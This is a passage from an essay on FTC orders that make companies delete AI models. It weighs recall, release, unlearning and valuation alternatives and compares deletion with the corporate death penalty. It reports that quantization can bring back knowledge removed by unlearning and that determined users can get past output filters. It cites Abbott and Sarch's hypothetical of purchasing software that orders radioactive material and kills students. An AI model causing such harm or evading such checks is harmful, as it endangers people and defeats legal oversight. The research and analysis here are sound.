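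Lee separates data-based deletion from use-based deletion. Data-based deletion takes away what a company built with unlawful data. Use-based deletion removes a model that hurts people when used, even if its training data was lawful, so it resembles a product recall. A recall requires proof that the product has a recurring hazardous defect in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A regulator can also start with a warning label or a minor repair, then stop production and require refunds if that isn't enough.

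This helps explain the gap in the Rite Aid order, which defined the models by their data although the FTC's complaint was about how Rite Aid used them. A clause patterned on a product recall would have named the faulty system, regardless of whose faces the vendor had used to train it.

Lee also objects that the loss from deletion can fall on companies that didn't break the law. One company may collect a dataset, another train a general model on it, a third adapt the model for hospitals, and a fourth run it. If only the collector broke the law, deleting the model hurts the other three, while the collector can keep the money it made from selling the data. Lee would still accept deletion when the offense is egregious or the potential harm is very large, but thinks most cases don't qualify.

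The objection is weaker for a company like Everalbum, which handled every stage itself. Even in a longer supply chain, the risk of deletion gives developers a reason to check their suppliers and to negotiate contracts that compensate them if the data turns out to be unlawful. This works better for a large developer than for a hospital, which has little chance of finding out what went into a model several suppliers away.

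### Releasing the model instead

Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, objects to destroying models at all. He points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't destroy the money when it recovers the profits of insider trading. He would have the FTC make the company hand over its model for public use. The company could keep using the model, and its competitors could use it too.

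Straub thinks releasing a model might deter violations more than deleting it does. A company can often rebuild a deleted model because its employees remember how they built it, but it can't take back what a competitor has received. Release would also keep US companies from losing access to a model while a foreign partner still has a copy.

Straub's proposal makes sense when the only objection is that the company profited, but releasing a harmful model would make matters worse. A released face recognition model could identify the same people for many more users, and a model that had memorized private records would expose them to anyone who downloaded it. Straub would remove personal data before release, or limit access to researchers where that isn't possible, but he applies these precautions mainly to datasets and assumes that the model can generally be published. The extraction of training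 data from ChatGPT makes that assumption risky. In a copyright case, release would also give the plaintiff many new sources of infringing copies to pursue. Straub does allow deletion when a model has no public benefit.

### Filters, license fees and machine unlearning

A developer can often stop unwanted outputs without deleting anything. It can add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or fine-tune the model so that it rarely gives those answers. Both are much cheaper than retraining. But Wilf-Townsend notes that determined users may still get the material out, so a court would have to decide how many failures to tolerate.

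Another option is to make the developer pay the copyright owner each time the model produces something too close to a protected work. This gives the developer a financial reason to prevent such outputs and lets its engineers decide how. Wilf-Townsend suggests setting the fee above the owner's loss if the court wants to discourage the outputs altogether. Someone would still have to detect these outputs and decide what counts as too close, and a cutoff of 80% or 90% identical text would be somewhat arbitrary.

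Courts could also base damages on what a license for the training data would have cost, but the two sides of the OpenAI litigation disagree about whether a market for such licenses exists. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. If the Alliance is right, courts could use market prices to estimate what a developer saved.

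Machine unlearning is more ambitious: it aims to remove the data's influence from the model itself. Achille, Kearns and colleagues survey the options in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2024), which uses the FTC's term for methods that stop short of destroying the model. The most reliable methods require preparation before training. For example, a developer can split its data into twenty parts, train a separate small model on each, and combine their answers. If one document turns out to be unlawful, the developer retrains only the model trained on that document, at about a twentieth of the cost of retraining them all. This saves little if the unlawful documents are spread across all twenty parts, and the combined system may perform worse than one large model.

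Most existing models have no such divisions, so developers have to adjust the finished weights, and it's hard to tell whether this has worked. Wilf-Townsend cites MUSE, a 2024 benchmark in which unlearning methods for language models generally failed to prevent privacy leakage and could damage the model's other abilities.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, found that quantization can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it needs less memory and computing power. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can return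 them to their old values. A company could therefore pass a court's inspection and then restore much of the forbidden material through a routine step, perhaps without intending to.

Better unlearning methods wouldn't solve every problem. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing certain outputs are different goals. A model may reproduce a cartoon character's appearance from other sources after the developer has removed every official picture, and a model that never outputs a person's address may still have it in its weights. Achieving either goal would still leave the company with its head start.

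Orders to make a model unlearn specific material can also be hard to draft. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to grant music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic over song lyrics. In *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, Su Li concludes from the decision that court-ordered unlearning is held back less by technical feasibility than by the lack of clearly defined, manageable terms. An order to delete the whole model is at least easy to understand, and Wilf-Townsend grants that deletion may sometimes be preferable because it is easier to administer.

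### What case-by-case valuation would cost

Supporters of model deletion can use this point to argue against his whole test. Kaminski, who otherwise praises his article, warns that calculating how much of a model's value came from unlawful data "could undo some of the central benefits" of the remedy. Without his test, deletion spares the regulator that calculation.

Calculating how much of a model's value came from unlawful data can be very expensive. A standard method, the Shapley value, measures how much a model improves when the developer adds a particular dataset, averaged over every possible combination of the other datasets. With ten datasets, an exact answer requires training 1,023 models, which would cost about $80 billion at GPT-4's estimated training cost. Researchers have developed cheaper approximations, and Wilf-Townsend's approach requires only a rough answer, but each side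 would still hire experts to dispute the other's estimate. The company would also have most of the relevant records. A court could reduce this advantage by presuming that all of the value came from the unlawful data unless the company showed otherwise. Disgorgement law already uses presumptions when calculations are difficult.

Valuation may also encourage companies to gamble. Suppose using unlawful data would raise a model's value from $90 million to $100 million, with a 50% chance of getting caught. If a court takes only the $10 million that the data added, the company still expects to gain $5 million by breaking the law. If the court deletes the model, the company expects to end up with $50 million by breaking the law, compared with a certain $90 million if it complies. A company that expects the court to look at proportions could also mix the unlawful data into a larger lawful dataset.

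A court could remove the expected profit without deletion by doubling the payment to $20 million, and Wilf-Townsend accepts such adjustments. But the court would have to estimate both the gain and the chance of detection. Deletion avoids both estimates but puts careful developers at risk. A company that checks its data thoroughly but still has a 20% chance of losing a $100 million model over an overlooked document faces an expected loss of $20 million, even if the document added nothing to the model. Wilf-Townsend's culpability question is meant to protect that company while leaving one that gambled on not being caught exposed to deletion. The second company would face deletion only if the regulator could prove what it knew.

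## Model deletion compared with the corporate death penalty

Few authors have directly compared model deletion with the corporate death penalty, so the comparison has to draw on separate legal scholarship about ending corporations and about punishing AI.

### Ending a corporation

"Corporate death penalty" usually means judicial dissolution, in which a court ends a corporation's legal existence, or revocation of the charter by which the state created it. Governments seldom use either as a punishment. The main historical example in Salon's *Bring back the corporate death penalty* is from 1890, when New York's highest court dissolved the North River Sugar Refining Corporation for abusing its corporate powers. Critics have since demanded the same for Wells Fargo, Equifax and others, with little result.

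Federal sentencing guidelines contain a financial version of the corporate death penalty. Section 8C1.1, printed in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Determining the Fine* (2013), applies to an organization that "operated primarily for a criminal purpose or primarily by criminal means." Under it, the judge sets a fine large enough to take all the organization's net assets, up to any statutory maximum. The organization may still exist legally, but without assets. Creditors are paid first, because the Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* define net assets as what remains after payment of all legitimate claims.

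Under the guideline, an organization loses everything only if it is mostly criminal, whereas the FTC's clauses cover a model developed even "in part" with the data at issue. Everalbum ran a real photo storage service and Rite Aid ran pharmacies, so neither would come close to meeting the guideline's test.

In *The Science Fiction of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Ramirez compares repeat corporate offenders with people sentenced under "three strikes" laws and argues that the state may need to "kill" a few corporations to deter the rest. She also likens punishing a corporation to punishing the robot in *The Terminator*, since neither can go to prison or feel shame, but she uses the robot only to illustrate her argument about corporations.

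### Arthur Andersen and the fear of killing companies

The best-known modern case is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms and the auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), prosecutors investigated Andersen for destroying Enron documents and, when plea negotiations failed, charged it with one count of obstructing justice. A jury convicted the firm in 2002. Andersen surrendered its accounting license, which effectively closed the firm.

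In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction. O'Connell and Patry, in *Andersen v. U.S.*, explain that the jury instructions had misstated what the law required. The ruling came too late to save the firm. No court had ordered Andersen to dissolve, so its "death" was a side effect of the prosecution and perhaps of other causes too. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes the law professor Samuel Buell, who considers the firm "already gravely wounded" by Enron and notes that BP and Siemens survived criminal cases.

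*Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the usual arguments about executing people to the firm and concludes that its end was justified. That conclusion is hard to accept because the firm's conviction was later overturned, and the risk of an irreversible mistake is one of the main arguments against capital punishment.

After Andersen, the Justice Department often chose deferred prosecution agreements, which let a company avoid conviction if it meets certain conditions. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the fear behind this policy, that a conviction could destroy a company, by looking at what happened to publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from his draft. Of 51 companies, 36 were still trading on the same exchange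 without having merged or changed their names, and 11 had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms. The other four had failed, none of them because of the conviction.

This is good evidence that a conviction rarely destroys a large company. It is weaker evidence about the most fragile ones, because prosecutors may have spared the companies they expected to fail. The sample also leaves out private firms, so it excludes Andersen (a partnership) and would exclude a start-up like Everalbum. A conviction mostly threatens a company's reputation and licenses, while model deletion takes away something the company may need to operate.

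### Who calls deletion a death penalty

Journalists have described the FTC's orders in terms of death. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms*, written after the Kurbo settlement, treats deletion as the death of the algorithm and a punishment for the company. It argues that large companies can absorb fines, but that losing their algorithms could ruin their revenue models.

Wilson (2024), in *Governing "Things"*, thinks deletion orders come fairly close to punishing the AI itself, and places them in a history that includes a French court's decision in 1494 to hang a pig for killing a child. This view doesn't fit the orders well, because the FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving its customers and never suggested that the face recognition model had done anything wrong.

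The law professor Gabriel Hallevy treats the AI as an offender in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposes three models of liability. Under the first, a person who commits a crime through an AI is guilty, much as an adult is guilty for sending a child to deliver drugs. Under the second, programmers and users are guilty if they should have foreseen the crime. Under the third, the AI itself is guilty. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, report that Hallevy adapts criminal sentences for humans to AI, with deletion as capital punishment and work for the public good as community service. They also cite critics who find these proposals poorly thought out.

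Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, discuss a "robot death penalty" as a civil remedy, mainly for preventing harm. They would consider it when a robot (a term they use broadly) is causing unjustified harm that nobody can otherwise stop, either because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is bound up with its programming. Courts already order the killing of dangerous pets and the shutdown of unreasonably dangerous machines. Lemley and Casey use shutdown to mean destroying all of the underlying code, since switching off one robot would achieve little if identical ones kept running. The company could still sell robots that run on different code.

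They think courts should rarely order a system destroyed. A system that has learned to behave in unusual ways may be useful for the same reasons that it is harmful, so destroying it also destroys what makes it useful. They would require strong evidence that the system does more harm than good and that no milder solution exists. They compare shutdown with executing people. They mention corporations when they ask whether robots might one day have rights, but they don't compare shutdown with corporate dissolution.

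### Abbott and Sarch on punishing an AI

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) quotes Hallevy's claim that there is "no substantive legal difference" between criminal liability for corporations and for AI, and builds a careful case for the claim before rejecting it.

They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable human is criminally to blame. In one example, software that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from their online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the purchase.

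Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which is an apparent obstacle to punishing software. Abbott and Sarch suggest that courts could attribute a developer's state of mind to an AI, as they already attribute an employee's to a corporation in order to convict it. In the Harvard case there is no guilty developer, so a court would have to examine the AI's own behavior. It might ask whether the system monitored its surroundings and adjusted its actions to make the harm more likely.

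Skeptics of corporate punishment object that a company's guilt always reduces to the guilt of individuals. After an oil spill, one can blame the person who carried out the safety checks, the people who designed them, or the managers who cut corners. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law could always find a guilty individual only if it criminalized tiny lapses of attention and let investigators search for them. A reasonable legal system leaves some harms without a guilty person, and in those cases it may make sense to hold the corporation, or perhaps an AI, liable. The FTC's cases, however, already have a responsible party. Everalbum described its own product falsely and could be held liable for doing so, so blaming its model would add nothing.

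The other objection is that these penalties can harm innocent people. A fine on a corporation costs innocent shareholders money, and destroying an AI may hurt an owner who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch answer that most punishment has this problem, as when a convicted parent has dependent children, and that the law should tailor the penalty in response. For corporations, they cite a proposal to pay the fine out of the bonuses of managers who contributed to the crime. For AI, they call destruction a "blunt remedy" and prefer reprogramming or civil remedies against the people responsible.

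Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI because it would require legal changes too large for the benefit it would add. A legislature would have to give AI legal personality, and courts would need a theory of its mental states. Legal personality might also lead to further rights, as it did for corporations, whose political spending the Supreme Court protected in *Citizens United* (2010). In 2019, Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime that would justify such changes. They would rather create new offenses for negligently designing or operating AI, make a designated "Responsible Person" answerable for each system, and perhaps expand civil liability.

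None of these drawbacks applies to an FTC-style order, because the company already has legal personality and a regulator can order it to delete software without deciding whether software can be guilty.

### Comparing the sanctions

The table separates the FTC's orders from Hallevy's proposal, since both involve deletion but have different targets.

| Question | Dissolving a corporation | FTC model deletion order | Deleting an AI as an offender |
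|---|---|---|---|
| Who did wrong? | The corporation, through its people | The company | The AI, in Hallevy's direct liability model |
| Does the target have legal personality? | Yes | The company does, but the model doesn't | Not unless a legislature grants it |
| Who can contest the sanction? | The corporation | The company, unless it settles | The AI, through some human representative, and its owner |
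| Can a court reverse it? | It can restore the legal entity, but perhaps not the business | Only if a copy survives or the company retrains | Only if a copy survives or someone retrains |
| Who else may lose? | Employees, shareholders, creditors and customers | The same groups, if they depend on the model, and firms that built products on it | An owner and users who may be blameless |
| Can the target return? | The same people can start another company | The company can train a similar model | Anyone with a copy can run it again |

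Dissolving a company doesn't necessarily get rid of its model. When a corporation closes, its assets are normally sold to pay its creditors, and a competitor may want to buy the model. If the regulator is concerned that the model exposes private data, dissolution alone could leave the problem in place under a new owner. Deletion destroys the model but leaves the corporation in existence. It also destroys value that creditors might have claimed, whereas under the sentencing guideline, creditors are paid before the fine takes the rest.

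Model deletion and the corporate death penalty differ less than they seem to in the opportunity they give for a defense. Lemley and Casey note that robots get due process at least indirectly, because their owners would lose valuable property. Companies the FTC targets have the same protection, but nearly all have given it up by settling. Other businesses that rely on the model aren't parties to the settlement and usually have no say in it.

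Andersen's experience suggests a precaution for contested cases. Andersen had no way to preserve its clients and staff, but Lemley and Casey point out that a robot death penalty, unlike a human one, may be reversible as long as a copy of the code remains. A court could have a neutral third party hold an encrypted copy of the model's weights until the company's appeals run out. The company would lose revenue in the meantime, but it would get its model back if it won.

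### Forfeiture and product recall

Forfeiture, in which the state takes property connected with an offense, may be a closer analogy than dissolution, because in the FTC's cases the company is the wrongdoer and the model is its property. Wilson describes an early English form, the deodand, in which an object or animal that had caused someone's death went to the king to be sold for the benefit of the poor. Under modern forfeiture, the state can take what an offender gained from a crime or used to commit it. A model trained on unlawfully obtained data resembles property gained from a crime, though the state destroys it instead of selling it.

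For a model that does harm in use, Lee's comparison with a product recall is better. The choice of analogy matters because a court thinking of forfeiture will ask how much of the model came from the violation, while a court thinking of a recall will ask whether the model is still dangerous. The corporate death penalty analogy directs attention to how bad the company is, which has little bearing on whether this particular model should exist.

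### Retribution

Retribution means giving an offender the punishment it deserves. Abbott and Sarch consider whether an AI could be punished in this sense when it can't feel anything. They suggest that it might have interests in the limited sense that a plant has an interest in water, but acknowledge that many philosophers think having interests requires beliefs and desires, or at least experiences.

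The penalty in an FTC order should match what the company deserves, and a model's value is a poor measure of that. Two companies could tell their customers the same lie and build models worth $1 million and $1 billion. Deletion would punish the second a thousand times as heavily for the same fault. Dissolution also costs a large corporation more than a small one, but the criminal-purpose rule at least reserves the loss of all assets for the worst organizations.

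Punishing AI might still satisfy the public. Ungless and colleagues reviewed the research on this and found that very little is known. In surveys by Lima and colleagues, people wanted to punish AI for causing harm but were mostly unwilling to give it the assets or independence that punishment would seem to require. They also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deter the AI from repeating its mistakes. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program split a fund unfairly, and participants gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less. They later recognized that money meant nothing to the program.

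Nobody knows whether deletion would satisfy anyone. Ungless and colleagues suspect that destroying a self-driving car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of software, and that people may not see deletion as harmful at all. They call for experiments to find out. Their review is about the wish to punish AI itself, so it doesn't show how customers of a company such as Everalbum would feel about an order to delete its model.

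### Deterrence

Deleting one model won't deter other models. Lemley and Casey note that sanctions deter robots only if their algorithms take sanctions into account. Deletion therefore has to deter the people who build and own the models, and it has an advantage over fines in doing so. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that corporate fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's stock price. Investors would probably find the loss of a main product harder to ignore.

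But a severe sanction deters companies only if they expect the government to use it. Markoff argues that fear of causing another collapse like Andersen's made prosecutors reluctant to convict large companies. The FTC may have shown similar restraint when it let Amazon keep its Alexa models. In the earlier example of a $100 million model, the expected gain from breaking the law would rise from $47.5 million to $87.5 million if the regulator ordered deletion for only one in five of the violations it caught.

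### Incapacitation and surviving copies

Incapacitation removes an offender's ability to repeat the offense. Deletion stops a company from using one model, but the company keeps its engineers and training code. If it also keeps the data, it can train the model again. The FTC's orders therefore require companies to delete the data too, but a company can still build a similar model lawfully, as Paravision did.

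A company could also train a successor on labels or synthetic examples that the old model produced. Rite Aid's clause covers such material more clearly than Everalbum's.

Copies outside the company are a bigger obstacle. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify, and an order against the developer doesn't bind these users. Lemley and Casey write that courts generally can't take property from people outside the case without due process, and they think sending customers an "upgrade" that disables a product they own goes too far. With open weights, the developer usually can't disable users' copies anyway, because the model runs on their own computers. The developer could also download its own model again, so the order would have to forbid using the model as well as keeping it.

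Deletion works best as incapacitation when the model runs only on the company's own servers. Access then ends for everyone at once, including customers who had no part in the violation. Someone still has to check for backups, since deleting a model leaves no public record comparable to a dissolved corporation's removal from the register.

### When deletion would end the company

Markoff proposes that prosecutors use deferred prosecution agreements only when a conviction would threaten a company's core business. Regulators could apply a similar test before ordering deletion. They would need to know how much of the company's revenue depends on the model, how long a lawful replacement would take, and whether the company could pay its bills until then. Rite Aid could run its pharmacies without face recognition, but a start-up that sells only access to one model would have nothing to sell until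 it had a replacement.

Suppose such a start-up has $30 million in cash and spends $4 million a month, which its revenue just covers. A lawful replacement would take six months and cost $10 million. If the company has to delete the model immediately, it needs $24 million for running costs and $10 million for the replacement, so it runs out of money before the replacement is finished unless investors provide more. If it gets ninety days, as Everalbum did, and keeps its customers during that time, it needs only $22 million and survives.

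Whether deletion works like a corporate death penalty can therefore depend on the deadline. A grace period would be hard to defend if the model were exposing people's medical records. But if the only objection is that the company profited from unlawful data, the regulator could allow the ninety days and make the company hand over what it earned from the model in that time. In the example, that might be up to $12 million, which would leave the start-up $4 million short again. The regulator could let it pay in installments.
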